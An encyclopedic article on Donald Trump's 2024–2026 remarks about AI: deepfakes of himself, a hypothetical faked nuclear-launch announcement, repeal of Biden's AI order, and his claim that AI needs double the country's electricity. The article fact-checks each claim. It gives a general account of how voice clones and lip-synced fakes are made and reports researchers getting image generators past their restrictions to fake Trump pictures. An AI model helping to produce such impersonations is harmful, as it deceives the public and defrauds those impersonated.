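# Donald Trump's remarks on AI, deepfakes and electricity in the 2024 campaign

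## Trump's first warnings about AI, to spring 2024

Donald Trump, US president from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) several times while campaigning to return to office. He called it possibly the most dangerous thing there is, described fake recordings of himself, and said it would need about twice the electricity the country produces. The best-known of these remarks come from a June 2024 interview on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the internet personality and wrestler Logan Paul. Before that, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he had accused the government of using AI against political speech, and on television in February 2024 he had complained that somebody had used it to fake his endorsement of a product.

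By then he was the leading candidate for the Republican nomination. He had entered the race in November 2022, he won the first two contests, in Iowa and New Hampshire, in January 2024, and by 12 March he had the delegates he needed, as Swann (2024), in *Social media accounts use AI-generated audio to push 2024 election misinformation*, noted for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Nor was AI a new subject for him. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet from his second term, he signed the first executive order on AI in 2019. (An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies.)

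### Making a fake

Since Trump's first term, generative AI had become available to anyone. This software is trained on large collections of examples and produces text, images, sound or video on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such software famous, on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Trump announced his candidacy, and image and voice generators reached a wide public around the same time. Jack Brewster of NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, told Swann that anyone with an internet connection now had the power of thousands of writers and technicians, free of charge.

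A deepfake is a recording or image, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Image generators learn which shapes and textures go with which words from a huge number of captioned pictures. These include many photographs of Trump, so a typed request can be enough to produce a fake still picture of him. Some companies forbid such requests, with mixed success. Brown and Klepper (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Fake images of Donald Trump with Black supporters highlight worries*, that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, got popular programs to produce pictures of Trump meeting Russian operatives.

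Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from samples of it. A developer first trains a model on recordings of many speakers, paired with transcripts, until it can turn text into speech and vary the pitch, timbre and pacing that distinguish speakers. A user then supplies a sample of the voice to be copied. The software converts the sample into numbers that describe the voice and uses them to turn whatever the user types into speech that sounds like that person. To make a video, the forger can alter the mouth in genuine footage to match the new audio. Samples of Trump's voice are easy to find because he has left thousands of hours of public speech. Audio alone is also cheaper to fake than video, and it has no visual errors, such as badly drawn hands or mistimed lips, for people to notice.

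### Biden's order and the promise to cancel it

Trump's first AI pledge of the campaign concerned the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), placed its heaviest demands on companies building the largest models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make those companies report their training plans, how they guarded their models against theft, and the results of safety tests. He was targeting models that might help amateurs build biological or nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception.

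Until officials settled on a better threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, and the threshold for them was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that capacity, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

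Biden asked for much less on deepfakes. He gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, detect AI-made material and label it, for instance by watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information in a picture or recording. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI generators from producing sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. Guidance was due within 180 days of the report, and within another 180 days the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label the government's own output. If every office had used its full time, the three steps would have fallen in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025. Nothing in this part of the order required private companies to label anything, punished the makers of deepfakes, or gave officials the power to take deepfakes down.

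On 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it in a speech that Barton (2023), in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, called meandering. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, he told the crowd that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted that week to "weaponizing" AI against Americans for their political speech. He promised that he would therefore cancel Biden's order on his first day back in office and outlaw any use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* treated the admission as Trump's claim and quoted no such statement from Mayorkas, only his view that AI was on the "right path" to dealing with its risks. Trump may have had the order's plans for detecting fakes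 in mind, since detection tools can be used for censorship as well as fact-checking, but he did not make that connection in the reported remarks.

The promise then went into the Republican platform, which the convention's delegates adopted on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The complaint was now broader. Republicans said that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and they wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, had a separate constitutional objection, that a president should not try to write AI law by decree. Other critics doubted that the order would achieve much without Congress behind it, as the Washington Examiner had noted the previous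 December.

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump kept his promise to repeal Biden's AI order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The opening paragraphs blame the previous administration for diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and give no reason for the repeal related to AI.

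Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, called for systems "free from ideological bias", and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance. The accompanying White House fact sheet added that Biden's order had put burdensome requirements on companies and AI under government control. It also wrongly attributed the repeal to the 23 January order; Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House that March dates the repeal three days earlier. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work under Biden's order as soon as the first repeal came out. He regarded the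 later order as a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

The case for repeal was first about censorship, then innovation, and then the cost to companies, and the later versions also expressed a suspicion of left-wing bias. None of these arguments mentioned fake recordings, even though Trump said between the Iowa rally and the platform that fake recordings were what frightened him about AI.

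### The interview with Maria Bartiromo

Trump said this in an interview with Maria Bartiromo, a Fox Business host. A clip came out on Friday 2 February 2024, and the full interview aired on Fox News two days later, according to Fox Business' *Trump says he wouldn't reappoint Fed Chair Powell*. Most of the conversation was about the economy, and AI came up when they were discussing money.

Bartiromo had asked about a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of the dollar that, unlike Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, the central bank would issue and control. Trump had sworn on 18 January never to allow one, on the ground that the government could then take people's money without their noticing (CryptoGlobe, 2024). He told Bartiromo that the currency was "very dangerous" and that a person might one day find their account empty. He then raised another danger unprompted, in the words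 The Hill quoted in its headline, *Trump: AI ‘maybe the most dangerous thing out there’*. He called it the most dangerous "of anything, because there's no real solution", and then named it: "the AI, as they call it. It is so scary."

Trump called the digital currency "very dangerous" and AI "maybe" the most dangerous thing. The Washington Times (2024) left out the "maybe" in its opening sentence but printed the full remark further down.

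Judging by his examples, the AI that Trump called the most dangerous thing out there was software for impersonating people. He said he had seen somebody "ripping me off the other day" with a clip that showed him giving a speech about their product. He would never endorse the product, he said, but "it looks like I'm actually endorsing it." He then made a brief remark about war, which Cryptonewz (2024), reproducing an article from the news site CoinDesk, quoted as "You can get that into wars and other things." The article took this to mean that deepfakes could change the tide of a war, while CryptoGlobe reported him as suggesting that they could lead to conflict. Both readings are plausible, but his sentence is vaguer than either, and "that" most naturally refers to a faked speech like the one he had just described. He called this a tremendous problem "in terms of security". In the reported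 passage he did not mention AI systems acting on their own, jobs or weapons.

"This is a problem that they better get working on right now," he also said, without explaining who "they" were. The reported passage contains no proposal, such as a law, an agency or a rule for the companies that make the software. It also doesn't mention Biden's order, which had set officials to work on labelling and detection and which Trump had promised two months earlier to cancel. That promise conflicted with his call for action, but the conflict is easy to overstate. The first report on fakes was not due until June, and even the finished guidance would have done little to deter somebody using a cloned Trump to sell merchandise. Still, the order was a federal attempt to address the problem he described, and he offered no replacement.

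"Even experts can't tell the difference," Trump told Bartiromo. A few weeks later, Swann gave two experts five misleading TikTok videos with suspiciously smooth narration. Hafiz Malik of the University of Michigan-Dearborn ran them through his detection software, which classed four as synthetic and flagged only parts of the fifth, giving a low-confidence result. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo also found AI-made sound in most of them. Experts could therefore often tell, at least with cheaply made videos; Malik said such voices tend to be monotonous and show little emotion. The experts Swann consulted also warned that detectors are imperfect and that the generators improve along with them. Trump's claim was more accurate for ordinary viewers, who don't have detection software.

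### The fakes in circulation

The fake that most alarmed election officials that winter imitated Biden's voice. In January, automated calls using it falsely told New Hampshire voters that voting in the state's primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. A political consultant later admitted to creating the call, which Brown and Klepper thought might be the first known attempt to use AI to interfere in an American election.

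Trump had been a target of fakes for longer, and some came from fellow Republicans. In June 2023 the campaign of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor and then his main rival for the nomination, posted a video that mixed real photographs of Trump and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on Covid-19, with AI images of the two men embracing. The next month Never Back Down, a political committee supporting DeSantis, ran an advertisement in Iowa in which a cloned Trump voice attacked the state's governor, Kim Reynolds. Trump had written the words in a post on his social network, Truth Social, but had never spoken them.

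Other fakes came from people who liked him. In early March 2024 the BBC reported on AI pictures of Trump among groups of smiling Black people, made while he was trying to win Black voters from Biden. The BBC traced one of them, a party scene, to Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida. Brown and Klepper reported that nobody had linked the pictures to Trump's campaign, and that some people around him were annoyed by them because they made his real efforts with Black voters look fraudulent. At least one began as satire before supporters shared it as evidence. Anyone who looked closely could tell the pictures were fake from the odd lighting and overly perfect details.

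The TikTok videos Swann examined had a different purpose, or perhaps no political purpose. In one, from 22 February, a narrator announced that Trump was quitting the race. More than 161,000 people had seen it before TikTok removed it. Another reported that he had had a heart attack. The accounts were new and several used his photograph, but their owners remain unidentified. An invented newsreader narrated the clips, so they were false stories about Trump rather than deepfakes of him speaking.

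None of these is the clip Trump described to Bartiromo. The DeSantis committee's advertisement comes closest because it used a copy of Trump's voice, but it promoted a candidate, and Trump was complaining about a commercial fraud. In the reported passage, he didn't name the product or the seller or say where he had seen the clip, which leaves very little information for finding it. He told the story again to Logan Paul in June.

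## The June 2024 interview with Logan Paul

Trump told the advertisement story again in an episode of *Impaulsive* released on 13 June 2024. The passage on AI lasts about six minutes. It was his most extensive public comment on the subject up to then, as Robertson (2024) pointed out in the Politico newsletter *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now*.

Paul and his co-host, Mike Majlak, normally interview wrestlers, rappers and internet personalities. In *Impaulsive*, an essay on the Trump episode, the media scholar Salvati writes that politics hardly came up in the 17 episodes they released in the six months before it. NBC News' *Trump appears on YouTuber Logan Paul’s podcast* described the interview as part of Trump's effort to win over young voters. Salvati adds that he wanted to reach young men in particular and preferred hosts who would not question him as reporters do. They recorded the episode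 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate.

The video had more than two million views on YouTube within a day, according to The American Conservative's *Trump Expands Audience with Influencer Logan Paul*. Trump appeared on 14 podcasts or video streams during the campaign, which Salvati says drew a combined 90.9 million views. That figure counts many people more than once and leaves out everybody who only listened to the audio.

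### What he called alarming, scary and dangerous

*AI #69*, by the blogger Zvi, has the fullest text of the passage, transcribed from a clip with some of the hosts' talk cut. Press accounts quote shorter excerpts. Where these overlap with Zvi's text, the wording differs only slightly, but the accounts differ more in what they say Trump was referring to.

Trump began with AI in general. He called it a "superpower", said that "you want to be right at the beginning of it", and in the same sentence called it "very disconcerting". He then repeated a host's word, "alarming", which Time's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* and the Washington Examiner's *Trump says he used AI to rewrite one of his speeches* both presented as his description of the technology. In Zvi's transcript, Trump replied, "You used the word alarming it is alarming," and a separate transcription in the Center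 for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) also has him crediting the host. Trump agreed with the word but immediately explained it with a single example, the fake advertisement, so "alarming" is tied more closely to impersonation than the press summaries suggest.

In February Trump had said little about the clip except that it seemed to show him endorsing somebody's product. In June he described how well it was made. He said that the voice was perfect and that "the lips moved perfectly with every word", well enough to satisfy a lip reader. "And that's scary," he said of the clip. A moment later he used the word "scary" again to introduce a worse case, in which a forger imitates a president announcing a nuclear attack. He called this case "so dangerous in that way", and the phrase "in that way" limits the remark to such forgeries. He did not call AI as a whole "so dangerous" in this interview, and his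 next remark was that in another way "what they do is so incredible".

Trump had just returned from San Francisco, where technology executives had raised money for him. He said they had shown him things "you wouldn't even think it's possible" to do. He then returned to the advertisement and recalled asking, "Did I forget that I made that commercial?"

Trump's second telling of the story raises doubt about who made the commercial. He said "They made a commercial" straight after talking about the people in San Francisco, so "they" could be those people, showing him what their software could do. In February, four months before the San Francisco trip, the makers in his story were strangers who were "ripping me off". He most likely had one clip in mind and told the story loosely, since both versions have the same plot. His remarks don't settle the question. Spectrum News 13 noted that he gave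 no further details about the advertisement, and he had given none in February either.

After remarks about China and the electricity that AI needs, Trump said that "we have to be very careful with it", but he didn't say how. Zvi noticed that nobody in the conversation used the word "regulation", and Trump again did not mention Biden's order.

Trump brought up loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and cannot be stopped. He said there are people who say that "it takes over the human race", and added, "It's really powerful stuff, AI. Let's see how it all works out." He reported this opinion without mocking it or adopting it, and moved on within two sentences. Zvi was delighted and thought Trump was treating an AI takeover as a normal and reasonable worry, but that reads more into the remarks than they support.

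One of the hosts then asked what would happen when AI became "super AI". "Then they'll have super AI," Trump answered. "Super duper AI." The New York Post's *Trump praises AI for rewriting speech ‘so beautifully’* (2024) and Bedigan's *‘You’re fired!’* (2024), a report for the Independent, both applied "super duper" to the program that rewrote his speech. In the transcript, however, he was deflecting a question about machines that did not yet exist, and the speech had not come up.

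### The speech rewritten in 15 seconds

Trump's example of AI being "used for good" was a speech. He said that someone he described as "one of the top people" asked whether he was about to give a speech, went "click click click", and showed him a new version about 15 seconds later. Trump thought it was beautifully written and said he was going to use it.

The host asked Trump what he had then told his speechwriter, and offered his old television catchphrase, "You're fired", as part of the question. Trump played along and repeated the line to "Vince", presumably Vince Haley, who wrote speeches for him, before dropping the joke with a laugh. He then explained to the hosts how the program worked. You tell it that you are writing about two young men who are great fighters, he said, meaning Paul and his brother Jake, and ask it to say some nice things. He improvised a result, in which Logan was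 a great champion and Jake was "also good".

Trump's demonstration doesn't quite match his story. He began by saying that the software had improved an existing speech, but by the end he was describing one written from scratch on request. He also said at first that it took 15 seconds, and later "a matter of literally minutes". Chatbots in 2024 could do either job in well under a minute, so there is no reason to doubt the core of the anecdote.

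At the end he made his prediction about jobs: "one industry I think that will be gone are these wonderful speechwriters". Spectrum News 13 judged that he was serious about this, unlike the firing. He then repeated how fast the software was and concluded with the mildest of his warnings that day, "It's a little bit scary." Press accounts take the phrase to refer to the speed, which is the natural reading, but he had made the prediction only two sentences earlier and may also have meant what that speed would do to speechwriters.

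The Biden campaign clipped this part of the interview and posted it with the caption "Trump claims his speeches are written by AI". That was false as a summary, since he had talked about only one speech, which existed before the software worked on it. Some reporters also overstated what he had said. Spectrum News 13 wrote that he said he had delivered the speech, and Bedigan that he claimed to have used it, but in the quotations they both print, he says only that he is going to use it. The New York Post was more careful, and Talking Points Memo's *Donald Trump Claims An AI Chatbot Wrote Him A Beautiful Speech* said that nobody knew when, or if, he had used the speech. Trump did not name the occasion, the program or the person who ran it. The words "out there" suggest that it happened in San Francisco.

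### The thirteen missiles

Trump's most serious remark about deepfakes in the campaign was a nuclear scenario, and it is specific enough to test. In it, a fake video shows the president of the United States announcing that "13 nuclear missiles" are on their way to another country and will hit their targets in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. That country has "no way of detecting" the fake, and its officials would have to rely on a code to find out whether the announcement was genuine. In the longer quotation printed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Logan Paul Tells Trump He’s ‘Become A Martyr’ In Wide-Ranging Interview*, Trump asked, "Who the hell's going to check?", since they have "like 12 minutes". They therefore respond with "maybe a counter attack" against the United States, even though the United States has launched nothing.

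Trump said he had asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whether Russia or China could tell that the video was "not really President Trump", and that Musk said there was no way. The reports contain no other evidence of the exchange, and Trump did not say when it took place or whether Musk gave reasons. If Musk was talking about the video alone, his answer was too absolute but not foolish, because detection software makes mistakes and 12 minutes is very little time to become sure. But a government that saw such a video would need to know whether missiles were coming, and it can find that out without deciding whether the video is real.

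A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect the hot exhaust against the Earth. The United States and Russia both keep such satellites in orbit, and China has been building up its own. The satellites can register a launch within about a minute. Ground radars then pick up the missiles as they rise above the horizon, and computers use the track to calculate where each will land. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both, and American warning crews look for agreement between them before treating an attack as real. In Trump's scenario, the satellites would detect no exhaust and the radars would have nothing to track.

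The 13-minute warning in Trump's example makes the fake easier to expose, at least if the missiles are land-based. A missile launched from the American plains takes roughly half an hour to reach Russia or China. Thirteen missiles that were 13 minutes from impact would have been in the air for about 17 minutes, and Russian or Chinese officers would already have seen them. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which fits his figure better and leaves less time to wait for radar, but satellites can see its exhaust too. Russian officials would also have to wonder why a president who had just launched a surprise attack would announce it on television 13 minutes before impact.

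Launch codes authenticate an American president to his own forces, which is not the purpose Trump described. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons contacts the Pentagon and proves his identity by reading a code from a card that he or an aide carries. The command centre then sends a coded order to the launch crews, who compare it with codes locked in their safes. Crews do not act on broadcasts, so a deepfake, however good, could not make them fire. A foreign government could not use the codes to check a televised address, because it doesn't have them and the address wouldn't contain one. Trump was therefore right that the target country could not rely on a code, but wrong that the reason was a shortage of time.

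Zvi dismissed the scenario in a few lines, arguing that 13 minutes is enough to check any codes several times, trace where the message came from and verify the claim physically. His point about codes fails for the reason just given, but the physical check is close to decisive against a fake if the country has working satellites and radars.

That country could also ask Washington directly. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The link has only ever carried text, partly because people weigh written words more carefully and translate them more accurately, so a cloned voice would be useless on it. An American president who learned of the fake could use the link to deny it, and a forger would find it very hard to break into. The link between Washington and Beijing is newer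 and less dependable, since Chinese officials have sometimes declined to take calls during a dispute.

Mainly the largest powers have these safeguards. India and Pakistan have no early-warning satellites of their own, and a missile fired from one would reach the other within minutes, so they would find it harder to disprove a false announcement in time.

Sensors can also be wrong. Time's report on the interview recalled that in September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five incoming missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and he thought it absurd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand.

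Petrov's case both helps and hurts Trump's argument. Petrov had minutes to decide and checked anyway. But he doubted the warning partly because so small an attack made no sense, and a convincing video of the president announcing a small attack would have weakened that reason for doubt. A deepfake is much more dangerous during a sensor failure than on its own, but a forger could not count on that coincidence unless he could also break into the warning system.

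Time's other example needed no technology beyond a website. In December 2016 a fake news story claimed that an Israeli defence minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Khawaja Muhammad Asif believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Time calls him the foreign minister, but he took up that post the following year. He was then defence minister, which makes the episode worse. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the dispute went no further. Asif had not consulted his intelligence services before he replied, or at least had not waited for them. Still, a minister can post a threat alone in a minute, but a nuclear launch needs the consent of other people, who would have asked for evidence of an attack.

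Forgers have used AI in real conflicts. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on Russian radio and television stations near the Ukrainian border, declaring martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin denied it the same day. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were exchanging air and missile strikes, a doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Hundreds of thousands of people viewed it, and several Indian news outlets reported it as fact. Neither fake is known to have changed any army's actions, but the second shows how readily people in wartime believe a fake that matches their hopes.

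A few weeks later, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers through the messaging app Signal. The attempt failed, and American officials thought it crude. But it targeted the people who advise on war and peace, through an app that some of them use for official business, and there was no public broadcast for anyone to deny. Early-warning satellites detect launches, so they are no help against a fake message about a government's intentions.

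## The claim that AI needs twice the country's electricity

Trump said he learned how much power AI needs at the San Francisco fundraiser he had mentioned to Paul. David Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, held it at his house on 6 June 2024. The guests included executives of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and "some AI leaders", according to Gulf Today's *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). Trump told Paul that they gave him $12 million, and *Trump Pitches His MAGA Machine to Tech Bros at San Francisco Fundraiser* (Ladden-Hall, 2024) reported the same figure.

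Trump talked to Paul about electricity a week after the fundraiser, but apparently didn't mention any doubling. In Time's account of that part of the interview, Trump said that America had to take the lead over China, that AI uses a great deal of energy, and that environmentalists could "hold us back". On 20 June he told Sacks and the other hosts of *All-In* that he had realised "at David's house" that AI companies "need electricity at levels that nobody's ever experienced before". Gizmodo's *Donald Trump Spews Word Salad About AI During All-In Podcast* includes that quotation, also without a figure.

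Trump told Elon Musk on 12 August, in a conversation on Musk's social network, X, that AI "requires twice the energy that the country already produces for everything", and called this shocking. A few sentences later, he said it needed "almost double what we produce now for the whole country", according to Rev's transcript, *Elon Musk and Donald Trump Interview* (2024). Musk, who runs an AI company, said "Sure" and returned to the subject of inflation without questioning the figure.

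On 5 September Trump used the figure in a prepared speech to business leaders, published by The Economic Club of New York (2024). He said the country would need "twice the electricity that we currently have right now for everything" to be dominant in AI. He promised to declare a national emergency to get it.

Trump has never said who gave him the number. In March 2026 he recalled that when he first got involved with AI, "they" told him it would take triple the energy the country had, and "some people said double"; he called either amount "crazy".

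### Doubling or tripling

Trump made two different claims to Musk. If the country needs double the electricity it produces now, AI would use half of the new total. If AI alone needs twice current production, the total would triple and AI would use two thirds of it.

American power stations generated about 4,300 TWh in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. Output has grown by a few percent since, too little to affect the comparison. A year has 8,760 hours, so 4,300 TWh is a constant output of about 490 GW. The doubling version therefore means adding the equivalent of some 490 large reactors that never shut down, and the tripling version about 980. (Trump often says "energy" where he evidently means electricity. Energy also includes petrol and heating fuel, so a literal reading would make the numbers several times larger.)

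In January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre project, at the White House. Its backers planned to spend $500 billion and later put its size at 10 GW. AI would need 49 Stargates to use as much electricity as the smaller version of Trump's claim implies. They would cost about $24.5 trillion, or roughly four fifths of what the American economy produces in a year.

Trump has never settled on one version of the claim, though the larger one has become more common. At Davos in January 2025 he asked for "double the energy" that America produces. Grant's *On AI, "We're Leading China By A Lot" Says Trump* quotes an undated remark to the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow: "More electricity than the entire country produces right now, by double". At the NATO summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, he said that AI needs more electricity than the whole country produces, and that "some people say almost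 double". Two weeks later, at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), he said first that AI companies need double the electricity "we have right now, maybe even more", and then that the industry needs more than double what the country produces for every business.

### What the forecasts support

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. That total includes ordinary computing for email, shopping and video, so AI's share was smaller.

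In *Data centers need a lot of energy*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Jacobson (2026) compared the Ankara remark with the newest forecasts. The Berkeley laboratory's June 2026 report projects that data centres will use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. Even if the country uses 5,000 TWh that year, a high figure, the top of that range is 765 TWh, or about 87 GW of constant output. The EIA's April 2026 outlook has a maximum of 15 percent in 2050, slightly below the top of Berkeley's range for 2030, which suggests how uncertain these forecasts are.

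The highest projection Jacobson found, from the Boston Consulting Group, was a little over 1,000 TWh, about a quarter of all American generation in 2023. Even the doubling version of Trump's claim would require more than four times that amount. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency's main forecast was that all the world's data centres combined would use 945 TWh in 2030. Brendan Pierpont of Energy Innovation, a think tank, told Jacobson that he saw no pathway for data centres to use more than the country's present total, "or even approach anything close to that level". Jacobson rated the claim Mostly False.

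None of these forecasts supports the claim that AI will double the country's electricity use. In some climate scenarios, American electricity use doubles by about 2050, mostly because cars, heating and factories switch to electricity.

Trump may have applied a forecast for data centres to the whole country. Several forecasts have data centres' electricity use doubling or tripling. Fortune (2026) reported in January that data-centre power demand was "set to triple by 2035". In March, Trump said that "energy demand" was expected to more than triple by 2035, and credited "a lot" of this to AI and the rest to new factories. The date and the multiplier match, but he was talking about the whole country. If the guests at Sacks's house told him that their own needs would double or triple, he could have made the same mistake there. This is a guess, since there is no record of what they said.

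Trump was right that electricity demand would rise, and he said so earlier than many politicians. American electricity use had hardly grown for over a decade before 2024, and utilities were used to planning for that. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, estimated in May 2024 that data centres would take between 4.6 and 9.1 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. Its latest range, which Jacobson also gives, is 9 to 17 percent.

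Biden's officials agreed that the need was urgent. In October 2024 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power or risk falling behind, as Gregory Allen recalled in *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Hundreds of gigawatts is further from Trump's number than it sounds, because the figure for clean power usually means the most that the equipment can produce, and solar panels average about a quarter of that over a year.

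### The argument about China

Trump used the figure in an argument that he set out most fully on the *Shawn Ryan Show* in late August 2024. He said that AI would be "the oil of the future" and that China would take over the industry unless America produced massive amounts of electricity, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Says Gas, Nuclear Will Provide 'Tremendous Electricity'*. He said environmental rules allowed "not a tiny fraction" of what was needed, and that he would supply it, mainly with natural gas and nuclear power. He had already ruled out wind on *All-In*, saying that a windmill "knocking out the birds" would not make the country competitive.

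The first step is the weakest. As Time pointed out, in 2024 chips and skilled people had limited AI developers more than energy had, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was already warning that power could become the bottleneck. That bottleneck was still far off. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the cooling and other equipment. At the higher figure, it would take 350 million of them to use 490 GW, and Nvidia was selling a few million a year. Power has since become a much tighter limit. Fortune reported that by January 2026 technology companies were trying to secure electricity from every source they could find, on or off the grid.

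China's record also counts against the idea that electricity decides the AI race. The investor Joe Lonsdale notes that China and the United States generated about the same amount of electricity in 2010, and China now generates more than twice as much. If electricity decided the race, China would be well ahead, but Trump says that America leads "by a lot".

Trump was right in New York that China was "already building massive electricity-producing plants" and that America was not keeping up. In office he has been less willing to admit this. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had more than double America's generating capacity, and Trump called the story "WRONG" (Schemmel, 2025, *Trump says every AI plant being built in US will be self-sustaining*). He argued that American AI plants would have private power stations. Even if true, that would not make the Journal's figure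 wrong. In March 2026 he said that America was building "similar amounts" to China, but China adds several hundred gigawatts of capacity a year, while American developers planned 63 GW for 2025.

The complaint about environmental rules has more merit. Permits for power stations and lines can take years, and the Daily Caller piece cites grid experts who feared that Biden's power-plant regulations would endanger the supply. It also cites Mark Christie, then a federal energy commissioner, who warned that old plants were closing faster than new ones replaced them. But the rules were only one cause of delay. Manufacturers of large gas turbines had enough orders to last until the end of the decade, and the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than ten years to build. Trump himself expressed doubts about nuclear power to the podcaster Joe Rogan that October (Portuondo and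 Camacho, 2024, *Trump cites cost and risks of building more nuclear plants*).

Developers build solar farms and batteries fastest. These made up 81 percent of the capacity that companies told the EIA they would add in 2025, and gas made up about 7 percent. Climate Power's *Trump Lies About "Unleashing All Forms of Energy" to Power AI* accuses Trump of holding back these quicker projects by cutting federal support for them. Climate Power campaigns against his energy policy, but the EIA's figures support its point about speed. Batteries only store power, though, and solar panels produce none at night, so a data centre that runs day and night also needs another source.

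That is the fair version of Trump's objection to wind, but he prefers a joke in which a family can't watch a debate on television because "the wind isn't blowing". A grid with many kinds of power station doesn't lose power whenever the wind drops. American wind farms generated about 450 TWh in 2024, more than twice what all the country's data centres used. Trump has also suggested several times that China makes wind turbines to sell to other people. In March 2026 he asked, "How many wind farms have you seen lately in China?", although China has more of them than any other country.

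### From a national emergency to private power stations

In New York, Trump had said the government would use emergency powers to approve new drilling, pipelines, power plants and reactors across the country, and that prices would fall by half or more within a year of his taking office. He declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and told agencies to use whatever powers they had to speed up energy projects. The order's list of energy resources includes coal, gas, oil, uranium and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight.

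He announced Stargate the next day, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank beside him, and said emergency declarations would help them get the electricity they needed. Two days later he addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos by video. In *The False AI Energy Crisis*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong noted that Trump paired his call for "double the energy" with a reminder that America has more coal, oil and gas than anybody. Wong argued that the alarm suited both Trump, who wanted to expand fossil fuels, and AI executives, who wanted power.

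In the same speech, Trump described a different plan. He said he had told the companies to build a power plant next to each data centre so that they would not "have to hook into the grid", which he said was old and could be "taken out". In a clip on the video service Grabien, he calls this "largely my idea". Companies were already doing it. Musk's xAI, for example, had been running gas turbines beside its Memphis data centre since the summer of 2024.

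Over the next year the private plan replaced the national one, as electricity bills became a political problem. By July 2025 Sacks, the host of the fundraiser, was the White House's AI and crypto czar. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described an event where his podcast and the government's AI policy were hard to tell apart. In January 2026 Trump called for an auction that would make technology companies pay for new power plants. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos that month he said AI plants needed "more than double the energy currently in the country" and told executives, "You can build your own electric generating plants."

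On 4 March 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and xAI came to sign his Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Trump read out five commitments, which are in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026), a transcript:

- to provide or pay for all the generation their AI projects need, adding capacity to the grid where possible
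- to pay for the upgrades to power lines and other equipment that their demand makes necessary
- to negotiate separate rates with utilities, and pay for the capacity built for them even if they don't use it
- to invest in jobs and training where they build
- to lend backup power to local grids in times of need

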